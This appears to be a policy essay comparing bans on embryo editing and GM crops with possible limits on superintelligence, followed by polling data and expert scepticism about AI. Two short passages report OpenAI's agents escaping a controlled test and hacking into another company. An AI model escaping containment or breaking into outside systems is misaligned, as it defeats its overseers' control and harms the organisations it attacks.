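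In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR. He had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father carried the virus, but fertility clinics already had safe ways to prevent him from passing it on, so the twins were exposed to the risks of editing for very little benefit. A third edited child was born later.

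Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and Chinese officials ordered He Jiankui to stop work. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, after finding that he had forged ethical approval. In 2021 China made it a specific crime to implant an edited or cloned embryo. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that he has since left prison and returned to gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government.

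According to McCarthy (2026), in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags*, He Jiankui is still the only researcher known to have edited human embryos for implantation. Embryo editing is a better test of prohibition than cloning, because a little-known scientist at a new university showed that it could be done and nobody is known to have followed him in almost eight years. However, a more discreet clinic might have escaped notice, since the authorities punished him after he had announced the births himself. McCarthy's article is mainly about a girl who died in 2025 after an experimental gene-editing treatment in Shanghai. Her doctors and their institutions never made the death public, although the hospital's ethics board had linked it to the treatment. The treatment did not involve embryos, but the case suggests that China's stricter rules still depend a good deal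 on doctors' honesty.

International rules have stayed loose. In 2019 specialists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on inherited gene editing. The director of the National Institutes of Health supported the idea, but BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* reported that the specialists' colleagues were divided. The World Health Organization published a framework in 2021 and planned to review its progress after three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no published review by the end of 2025.

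### The attempt to revive embryo editing

Companies have begun to challenge the prohibition openly. In the summer of 2025, the biotechnology entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about her plans for gene-edited babies. Her first company closed the following March after a dispute between its founders, and she started another, Origin Genomics. A San Francisco rival, Preventive, has raised $30 million. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) lists among Preventive's backers Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Oliver Mulherin, the husband of OpenAI's Sam Altman. Investors like these are a problem for Geoffrey Miller's theory that stigma can starve a field of money, because a small company needs only a few rich backers who don't mind the stigma, even if it may deter most others.

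Their main legal obstacle in the United States is a clause of about 100 words in Congress's yearly spending bills. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that for roughly a decade the clause has stopped the FDA from considering any trial with edited embryos. Such trials need the FDA's approval, so the clause amounts to a ban, but it lapses if Congress leaves it out. In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026), Tie says she hopes to gather enough data to persuade Congress to drop it. Origin is testing its editing tools on cells from donated embryos. One couple who donated three embryos, and also invested in the company, want to avoid passing on a mutation that causes bowel cancer.

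A company could also go abroad. Undark cites reports that Preventive has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates, and that another start-up, Bootstrap Bio, has considered trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. The law professor Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". Fortune (2025) counts countries that only restrict funding among the 70 usually said to prohibit embryo editing, and a privately financed clinic could ignore such a restriction.

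The science has improved as well. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies, from Cambridge and Columbia universities, of base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting through both strands. Both teams found that the technique reduced the risk of damaged chromosomes, but they also found unintended changes elsewhere in the DNA and some embryos in which only some cells carried the edit.

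The strongest organised opposition comes from the rest of the gene-therapy business. In May 2025 three bodies representing companies and scientists in the field called for a ten-year global moratorium on inherited gene editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) lists ways to enforce it, such as stronger laws, no funding or academic credit for people who break it, and limits on access to equipment. The three bodies repeated the call in November. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) warns that the new ventures could undermine public trust in all of genetic medicine.

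These bodies have a commercial interest in the matter. Their members sell treatments for patients who are already alive, and those sales would suffer if harm to an edited baby turned the public against gene editing. They are an example of Olson's small group with a lot at stake, in this case asking for a restriction. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that their call has no legal force. It could still make it harder for a start-up to hire specialists and buy supplies.

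### Why restraint held, and what AI lacks

Cloning and embryo editing have so far offered very little profit. Almost everyone who wants a child can have one without cloning, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can create several embryos and have a clinic choose a healthy one. Editing has a clear medical advantage only where every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, which found that such cases probably account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. They are more common elsewhere. Perhaps thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa would pass on sickle cell disease to every child, but few of them could pay much.

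Max Berry, a biotechnology founder, told a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 that editing embryos makes sense only for enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer. Editing for intelligence may not work, because so many genes affect it. If it did, a large market would appear, like the one AI developers already have, and the prohibition would be much harder to maintain.

The medical danger is also unusually easy to picture. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing. If the edit took effect in only some cells, the sample may look healthy when the rest of the embryo is damaged. The ethicist Laurie Zoloth told Hunt that nobody can run a trial without a pregnancy and a child. Any victim would be identifiable, and a court could trace the harm to a particular doctor. Present AI products can harm identifiable people too, but a catastrophe caused by superintelligence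 would have no victims to present in court until it happened.

Many institutions can block medical work because practitioners need permission to do it. A doctor can lose a licence, an ethics board can refuse a trial, and a patent holder can set terms. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which controls important CRISPR patents, writes into its licences a ban on using the technology to make inherited changes. He Jiankui had to get round several of these checks. China had no specific crime for what he had done, so the court convicted him under a law on medical practice. A programmer needs no licence to train a frontier model, and the nearest equivalent to these checks in AI would be control over advanced chips.

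The ban on cloning has held mainly because of moral revulsion, since governments that disagreed on other questions about embryos all rejected cloned babies. People object less strongly to gene editing. In 2020 the Pew Research Center found majorities in all 20 countries it surveyed in favour of editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, although majorities in 16 of those countries also called research on gene editing a misuse of technology. The prohibition on editing therefore depends more on concerns about safety, and it will weaken as the tools improve. AI faces no comparable taboo, because millions of people already use it for ordinary work.

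Both prohibitions also drew a clear line. Putting a cloned or edited embryo into a womb is a single act that lawmakers can define, and forbidding it left nearly all of genetics legal, including profitable treatments. Such a line is harder to draw in AI, where developers approach superintelligence by improving products already on sale.

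## Genetically modified crops: blocked in Europe, planted elsewhere

Governments banned human cloning before anyone could sell it, but genetically modified (GM) crops had already passed the regulators and reached the shops when Europeans turned against them. A GM crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in a laboratory, usually by adding a gene from another species. Nearly all the GM crops that farmers grow are herbicide-tolerant, insect-resistant or both. Herbicide-tolerant plants survive a weedkiller that destroys the weeds around them, and insect-resistant plants make a toxin, called Bt after the soil bacterium it comes from, that kills certain pests.

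The European Union approved imports of a herbicide-tolerant soya bean from the American company Monsanto in 1996, and an insect-resistant maize in 1997. Shoppers did not seem to mind at first. Mohorčich (2018), in *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us*, reports that Zeneca sold British shoppers a tomato paste in cans labelled "genetically altered", and that the paste outsold all its competitors in the summer of 1996. By 1999, the big British supermarkets were competing to remove GM ingredients from their own products.

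### How supermarkets came to refuse

In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or "mad cow disease", had probably spread to people, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. This left Europeans less willing to believe officials who told them a food was harmless, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. That autumn the first American GM soya arrived, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers couldn't choose to avoid it.

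Campaign groups such as Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had been preparing their case since the 1980s. Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026) lists the main charges: the "Frankenfoods" might cause allergies or spread antibiotic resistance, the new genes would escape into other plants, and seed companies would gain control over farmers. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece, but hardly changed in the Netherlands. Mohorčich cites work by the social psychologist George Gaskell, who found that opposition grew with the amount of press coverage, hostile or not.

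Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Almost every large supermarket chain and food manufacturer in western Europe followed. Schurman (2004) argues in *Fighting "frankenfoods"* that the structure of the food industry was a primary reason the campaign against GM food worked. A few big chains dominated European food retailing and competed hard on quality and reputation. They could also easily buy unmodified ingredients, so they had little reason to defend Monsanto.

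Supermarkets were an exception to Mokyr's rule that markets ignore dislike, because someone who distrusts a supermarket's soya may do the whole week's shopping elsewhere. If 5 per cent of customers would do that and the rest don't care either way, the supermarket will replace the soya if doing so costs only a fraction of a penny per product.

The same campaign had much less success in the United States. Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, conclude that it effectively closed the British market but that the American movement had a negligible impact. American food processors were more concentrated than American shops, so worried retailers had less power over their suppliers. "Negligible" is a bit strong, since American farmers gave up a GM potato after restaurant chains worried about campaigns over their chips.

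### The moratorium, the trade ruling and the opt-out

European governments blocked new crops without passing a law against them. A company applied to one country's regulator, and the other countries could object or ask for more data. Austria, Denmark, Greece and Luxembourg did so repeatedly, and the campaign groups supplied them with papers and scientists. By the end of 1998 the approval system had stopped working. In June 1999 five governments, including France, which had supported the technology two years earlier, said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM food. This de facto moratorium ended in May 2004, when the European Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn.

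The United States, Canada and Argentina complained about the moratorium to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" in approvals, and that bans on particular crops in six European countries lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, or whether Europe was entitled to require approval. The EU accepted the ruling and later settled with Canada and Argentina, but its governments kept disagreeing about individual crops.

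In 2015 the EU tried to end the deadlock with a directive that lets each member state forbid farmers to grow an approved GM crop on grounds other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. Within months, seventeen countries opted out entirely, and Belgium and Britain opted out for some of their regions. Supporters hoped that governments free to ban a crop at home would stop blocking it for everyone else, but they haven't. One insect-resistant maize approved in 1998 is still the only GM crop that European farmers may grow.

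The supermarkets' decision mattered more than any of these measures. The moratorium applied only to new approvals, so the soya and maize that the EU had already approved stayed legal to sell, but the supermarkets removed them anyway. These ingredients did not return when the moratorium ended, and the WTO could not make supermarkets use them because it rules only on what governments do. A buyer's refusal also affects farmers in other countries more easily than a law does. Mohorčich describes farmers outside the EU who avoided GM seed because European buyers might reject the harvest.

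The law mattered more in farming, because farmers may not plant unapproved seed even if shops want the crop. It also helped retailers by requiring labels on GM food. But meat, milk and eggs from animals given GM feed need no label, and European farms import millions of tonnes of GM soya a year as feed. The supermarkets' veto was therefore much weaker when shoppers couldn't see that GM crops had been used.

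### Where farmers planted the crops

The world's GM area kept growing through every stage of the European dispute. The areas below are industry figures that Mohorčich reproduces.

| Year | World area of GM crops (million hectares) | Events in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.7 | First GM soya imports |
| 1998 | 27.8 | Approvals stop |
| 2004 | 81.0 | Moratorium ends |
| 2006 | 102.0 | WTO ruling |
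| 2015 | 179.7 | Opt-out directive |
| 2016 | 185.1 | – |

In 2016 the United States had 39 per cent of the world's area of genetically modified crops, Brazil 27 per cent, Argentina 13 per cent and Canada 6 per cent, together about 157 million hectares. Europe had little more than 0.1 million hectares, nearly all of it maize in Spain.

Some research and investment left Europe too. The German company BASF won approval for a GM starch potato in 2010, but in 2012 it gave up selling GM crops in Europe and moved the headquarters of its plant-biotechnology business to North Carolina. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug companies, found that an earlier protest movement had weakened the supporters of biotechnology inside those firms, some of which then shifted investment away from domestic projects.

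### What Europe gained or lost by refusing

*A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* (Klümper and Qaim, 2014) combined 147 studies and gives the best-known estimate of the benefits. On average, GM crops raised yields by 22 per cent and farmers' profits by 68 per cent, and reduced the quantity of pesticide used by 37 per cent. The gains were larger in developing countries, where farmers often had no other good way to control insects.

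The average can mislead because pesticide use fell with insect-resistant crops but showed no clear reduction with herbicide-tolerant ones. Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who has often criticised GM crops, estimated in 2012 that they had increased American pesticide use by about 7 per cent over 16 years, because weeds evolved resistance and farmers sprayed more. Many of the 147 studies also compared farmers who had chosen GM seed with farmers who hadn't, and those who chose it may have been better at farming. In 2016 the US National Academies reported no sign in national statistics that GM crops had made American yields rise faster. They also found no good evidence that GM food was less safe to eat than other food, which counts against the fear that had most influenced European shoppers.

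Europe probably gave up less than the average gain, because its pest problems are mild and its farms are well equipped. Shoppers there would have noticed few benefits anyway, since the first GM crops mainly saved farmers money and trouble.

Golden Rice was meant to benefit the people who ate it. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues described rice plants modified to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life because of a decade's delay in approving the rice. They also calculated that the delay made sense only if the Indian government saw costs of at least $199 million a year in approving it.

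Their calculation treats Golden Rice as available from the early 2000s, which is doubtful. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and a much better one appeared only in 2005. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that the main obstacle was breeding a golden variety that yielded as well as the rice that farmers already grew. Opponents did slow the work and make it more expensive. Protesters tore up a Philippine field trial in 2013, and in 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit for growing the rice, three years after regulators had granted it. Some children have probably lost their sight or died because of the opposition, but the figure of 1.4 million life-years also includes losses from the breeders' delays.

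### Europe relaxes its rules for gene-edited plants

The EU has partly reversed its position. Newer techniques such as CRISPR can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species, and the result may be impossible to tell from an ordinary variety. The EU's top court ruled in 2018 that these plants still fell under the GM laws. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved separate rules for them by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). National governments had already approved the rules, although the Council of the EU's record shows that six voted against and three, including Germany, abstained.

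The regulation divides gene-edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with at most 20 genetic changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials have verified this, the law treats them much like any other plants. All other gene-edited plants fall into category 2. They still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label, and member states may still forbid farmers to grow them. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) explains that herbicide tolerance and the production of insecticides disqualify a plant from category 1. Those traits made GM crops successful in the Americas, so the EU has opened its market to a different kind of crop while keeping most of its barriers to the old kind.

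The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026, but the European Commission says it will apply only from 17 July 2028, and gene-edited plants remain under the old GM rules until then. Opponents are trying to stop it before that date. GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports that the Slovak government has sued in the Court of Justice, and organic breeders and others in the lower EU court. Gerd Winter, the lawyer behind the second case, told taz in *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* that the number of changes to the DNA is a poor guide to risk, because a small edit can have a large effect. The biologist Detlef Weigel, quoted in Último Segundo, defends the distinction because nature produces the same small changes by mutation. Winter is right that the number of edits doesn't measure danger, but his point applies equally to conventional breeding, which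 the law leaves alone.

The food industry has changed sides since 1999. FoodDrinkEurope, which represents manufacturers, supports the new rules, and most of the open opposition comes from organic farmers, environmental groups and producers who sell food as GM-free. Shops will also find it harder to refuse these plants, because seed bags must carry a category 1 label but the food will not. Private GM-free labels could fill that gap. The Austrian trade association ARGE Gentechnik-frei announces in *„Ohne Gentechnik hergestellt“ und Bio künftig noch wichtiger für Transparenz und Wahlfreiheit* (2026) that it is adapting its GM-free standard to cover gene editing. If enough shoppers ask for that label, supermarkets could keep the plants out again, though they would now have to pay for the paperwork to trace them.

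### What a regional refusal of AI would need

Europe's refusal pushed GM farming elsewhere and affected which crops spread. Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, describe how some of the largest companies cut their agricultural investment in the late 1990s, narrowed it to a few crops or sold the business. GM varieties took over in animal feed, cotton and processed ingredients, while wheat and most fruit and vegetables stayed unmodified even in the United States. Grain from many farms travels through the same silos and ships, and North American farmers feared that even a little GM wheat would lose them customers in Europe and Japan. Monsanto shelved its GM wheat in 2004, partly for this reason. European buyers thus had influence abroad where sellers could not cheaply keep GM and unmodified crops apart.

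AI developers can separate their markets far more easily than wheat farmers can. A company can switch off a feature for European users, or withhold a model from them, while selling it everywhere else. Losing Europe would reduce the company's revenue and might deter some investors, which could slow its work as it slowed crop research. But the loss would stop a project only if nobody else could replace the income from European customers.

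A boycott of advanced AI by European businesses would also be harder to organise. Supermarkets gave up GM soya at almost no cost because ordinary soya did the same job. A bank or hospital that gave up the best AI might fall behind competitors that kept it. Boycotts would be more likely if a safer kind of AI could do the same work and buyers could reliably check which kind they were getting.

Europe controlled nothing that a farmer in Iowa needed, but it does control one thing that AI developers need, the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. The Dutch company ASML is their only maker. If the Netherlands and its allies refused to sell or service these machines for certain purposes, even developers with no European customers would be affected. The effect would take time because existing chips would keep working, and governments would have to give up sales and resist pressure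 from states that see AI as a race.

A country that keeps GM maize out of its own fields has mostly got what it wanted, even if farmers in Argentina plant it. Banning superintelligence at home would protect a country only by changing what developers abroad do, because a dangerous system built elsewhere would still put it at risk.

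## What the public thinks of superintelligence

Most Americans now distrust AI and tell pollsters that its developers should slow down. So far this has had much less effect than European shoppers' distrust of GM food, which led supermarkets to drop it within about three years.

Scepticism about superintelligence can mean distrust of AI and of the people who build it. It can also mean the belief that nobody can build a superintelligence, or that nobody will for a long time. People who distrust AI companies have a reason to restrain them, but people who think superintelligence is a fantasy tend to see little point in a law against it.

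Many Americans distrust superintelligence, but not many dismiss it as unrealistic. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two thirds favoured a pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. The institute also reports that 49 per cent expected superhuman AI within five years.

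### Polls on slowing and stopping AI

The polls of autumn 2026 followed an alarming summer. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Straits Times report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll, recounts how OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another leading developer, and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, covered his resignation alongside a poll on a bill to prohibit superintelligence.

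The table gives these and other national polls from September to November, with the questions as the pollsters or the press reported them. CBS and Quinnipiac published their own results in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The AP-NORC results are from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), the ABC results from The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, and the American part of a Politico poll from The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, and *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) describes one by the polling firm Blue Rose Research.

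| Poll | Date and sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Published 9 September; over 1,300 likely voters | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue it | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
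| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Slow it, but don't stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September; 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; adults | What should US AI companies do (four options) | 30% stop "until their safety can be evaluated", 47% slow down |
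| Bryson Gillette | Late September; 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build superintelligence, meaning AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |
| AP-NORC | Published October; adults | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October; adults | Is AI good or bad for society; how high is the risk of human extinction | 57% bad, 42% good; 33% "high risk" |
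| Blue Rose Research | Published November; just over 2,000 adults | Would you push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% would |

Few Americans in any of these polls want AI development to speed up, but far fewer choose to stop it when slowing it down is also an option. In the Quinnipiac poll, only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop, and the option they chose would let work resume after a safety evaluation.

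Some people would probably oppose superintelligence even if it were proven safe. Blue Rose asked people about the futures that AI companies describe as success, and Teslo reports that 65 per cent rejected a world without work and 59 per cent did not want to live in a world run by superintelligent AI. She concludes that people are rejecting the hopeful version of the technology as well as the catastrophic one. However, they are judging a world that nobody has lived in, and they might feel differently about not working if they knew where their income would come from.

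Opinion is similar in other Western countries. Public First put its question on pausing to adults in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain as well as the United States. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, and between 30 and 40 per cent in each country wanted development to continue. However, Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, which draws on a survey of nine countries, describes people who use AI, see its benefits and want it regulated but not banned.

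People in much of Asia are more enthusiastic about AI than Americans are. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Ipsos found in 2024 that 83 per cent of its Chinese respondents and 39 per cent of Americans thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos's online panel in China is more urban and better educated than the country as a whole, so the true gap is probably smaller. Neither survey asked about superintelligence, and people who like current AI products may not want it. Still, if American opinion forced developers to slow down, some of the work might move to countries where the public would object less.

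### How wording changes the answers

In May 2026, a YouGov poll found that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast (YouGov, 2026). *How America Turned Against AI According to the Poll Data* (Alberto, 2026) includes a Politico poll from the same month that put the figure at 44 per cent. Public opinion does not move 27 points in a few weeks without a major cause, so most of the gap must be due to differences in the wording, the choice of answers or the sample.

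Two polls on the pace of AI show the effect of offering "not sure" as an answer. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16 per cent chose it in February, while 63 per cent said "too quickly", 19 per cent chose the right pace and 2 per cent said "too slowly". In AP-NORC's October poll, the three answers added up to 99 per cent. Almost the same share were worried about speed, but more people chose each of the other two answers. People without a view seem to choose the milder answers when they have to pick one. The similar main figures also suggest that the summer's incidents changed fewer minds about the pace of AI than the headlines implied.

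Fear of human extinction from AI can appear to be a minority view or a large majority view, depending on the poll question. In the ABC poll, a third of Americans saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. In the Politico poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity: 17 per cent thought it almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the danger at one in a hundred could honestly tell Quinnipiac they were concerned and tell ABC the risk was not high.

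Mentioning opposing views can also lower support. In 2023 YouGov found that 58 to 61 per cent of Americans would support a pause on some kinds of AI development. Other researchers asked almost the same question, but played down the number of technology leaders who had called for the pause and added that others disagreed. They found 51 per cent support. YouGov still got 60 per cent support with a version that included an opposing view, so mentioning opposition can't fully explain the lower figure.

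Americans can sound friendlier to AI when the question is a moral one. When researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, 49.5 per cent disagreed that it would. Many people evidently want AI development to slow down but don't think it is morally wrong.

Campaign groups and companies commission polls to support their case, and they can choose the questions. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, reports 86 per cent support for a guaranteed off switch, which hardly anyone would oppose if it had no drawbacks. But Quinnipiac, which has no such cause to promote, also found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards, even if they slowed development. The sponsor seems to affect support for drastic measures more than support for general oversight. Data for Progress,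 a progressive firm, described a specific bill and found 68 per cent support for a pause combined with a ban, while Public First asked people to weigh a pause against further benefits and found 48 per cent support.

### How strongly people hold these views

Many people will give pollsters an opinion on something they know nothing about. The political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked Americans about the "Public Affairs Act of 1975", a law they had invented, and about a third took a position. Superintelligence is more familiar than a fictitious law, but most people have had little reason to think about how a government would ban it or what they would lose if it did.

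The best evidence of how lightly people hold these views is Jain's (2026) *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent said that AI would probably drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected AI to end humanity and still cared more about at least two other issues. "Don't care" is a little harsh, because some of them may think they can do nothing about it, but a politician choosing what to campaign on would treat those who feel powerless and those who don't care alike. The poll also predates the summer's news, and the proportion who rank AI highly may have grown since.

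People also keep using AI despite their distrust. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users by OpenAI's count in October 2025, and chatbots together now have more than a billion. AInauten's *Two-thirds of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly* cites Pew's finding that 49 per cent of American adults use chatbots at least occasionally, up from 33 per cent in 2024, although only 16 per cent expect AI to be good for society. Alberto cites a Gallup survey of Americans aged 14 to 29 in which the share who felt excited about AI fell by 14 points in a year, to 22 per cent, and by 18 points among daily users, while use held steady.

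People can use a product and, without contradiction, wish that nobody had built it. In the ABC poll, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, and 42 per cent said it was good for society. A student who gives up chatbots has to do more work and, like Olson's customers, changes nothing by acting alone. People who keep using AI may therefore be sincere in distrusting it, but their use gives the companies money and a large group of people who would miss the product.

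### When opinion changes policy

In a 2014 article, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with later government decisions on 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States. They reported that even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. Once Gilens and Page allowed for the views of the rich and of organised interests, ordinary people's preferences had almost no separate effect. Critics reply that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, so it is hard to tell whose views influenced a decision. The bias towards the status quo is harder to dispute. In an extreme case, Congress never banned human cloning despite overwhelming public disapproval.

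The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies tend to win on technical subjects that voters ignore, where lawmakers depend on industry for expertise. Once voters care about a subject, politicians worry about losing their seats and lobbying becomes less effective. On this theory, the 6 per cent who rank AI among their top issues matter more than the 64 per cent who think it is developing too fast. Local disputes over data centres may increase the 6 per cent, since noise from a nearby data centre gives people a more immediate reason to vote on AI than the risk of extinction does.

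Voters who want AI restrained may also not know which candidate would do it. In the AP-NORC poll, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on the subject. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and 67 per cent disapproved of his handling of AI. Mousicos notes that Congress had passed no federal AI law by the end of October, although Trump had met the heads of the leading companies a month earlier.

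The public also distrusts the institutions that would have to enforce any limits. The University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, more than the 59 per cent who doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and Gallup (2026) found that only 27 per cent trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent a year earlier. Even so, most people told Reuters/Ipsos that federal officials should play a major part in setting safety standards. Perhaps they prefer a regulator they doubt to having none, but opponents of a new agency can easily appeal to that doubt.

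Public alarm about AI dates back to at least August 2023, when Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported on an AI Policy Institute poll in which 72 per cent of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. Developers released many generations of more capable models over the next three years.

### Experts who doubt that superintelligence is near

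Disbelief in superintelligence is mostly found among specialists. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case for it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way their employees worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other cautious institutions to be at least as slow with AI.

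They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea. People have always extended their abilities with tools, and people working with AI may remain as capable as AI on its own. In their view, safety depends on a system's power, meaning how far it can change the world around it, and humans can limit that power through audits, monitoring and ordinary computer security. They therefore want governments to make society more resilient. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies, which they think would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power.

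Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly answer the objection that chatbot use has grown. When they wrote, about 40 per cent of American adults had tried generative AI, but one estimate put its share of working hours between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent. Events inside AI companies are a more serious problem for their argument about slow adoption. OpenAI's agents hacked another company during a test, without any hospital or court having to adopt them first. Slow adoption by customers also does little to restrain a developer that uses its own models to build better ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better security would have contained the agents, and they may be right, but a leading company evidently did not have it.

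Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, believes that machines could one day surpass people but that current methods won't get there. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) he argued that systems trained on huge amounts of text learn statistical patterns and fail on unfamiliar problems, and that they also need explicit rules and symbols. In 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Marcus points out that many newer systems write and run computer code, which is symbolic, and he takes this as support for his view. This may support his theory, but it doesn't reassure people who were counting on the limits he described to hold back AI.

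Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan properly. In January 2022 he told an interviewer that no text-trained model, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. His broader claim could still be right, since describing a table is much easier than running a household robot. He has founded a company to pursue a different design, so he too disputes the route to human-level AI and how long it will take.

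### How doubt can work against regulation

In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examines the political uses of doubt about superintelligence. He defines sceptics as people who doubt that anyone will build superintelligence, that it would be catastrophic, or that it deserves attention now. He thinks most of this scepticism is honest. He calls it politicised when people spread doubt for some purpose other than improving understanding. Tobacco companies did this when they questioned the link between smoking and cancer, and one tobacco executive's 1969 memo described doubt as the company's product.

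Baum expected the tobacco industry's method of casting doubt on the science to work well against AI regulation. AI companies could have a strong profit motive and plenty of money, and respected experts were already sceptical. The science is also less certain than it was for tobacco, since researchers could count cancer deaths but cannot study a superintelligence before it exists. Opponents of a law only need to persuade legislators that the question is still open, because legislators will then often put off the decision.

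His prediction has come true only in part. Several heads of AI companies have promoted superintelligence, which helps them to attract investors, and some now call for slower development. Politicians have been more willing to use doubt. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. In August 2025 Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, dismissed the idea that general AI is imminent as a harmful distraction. An argument is no weaker because it suits somebody's interests. Both men may mean what they say, and accusing every sceptic of working for industry would also be a political tactic.

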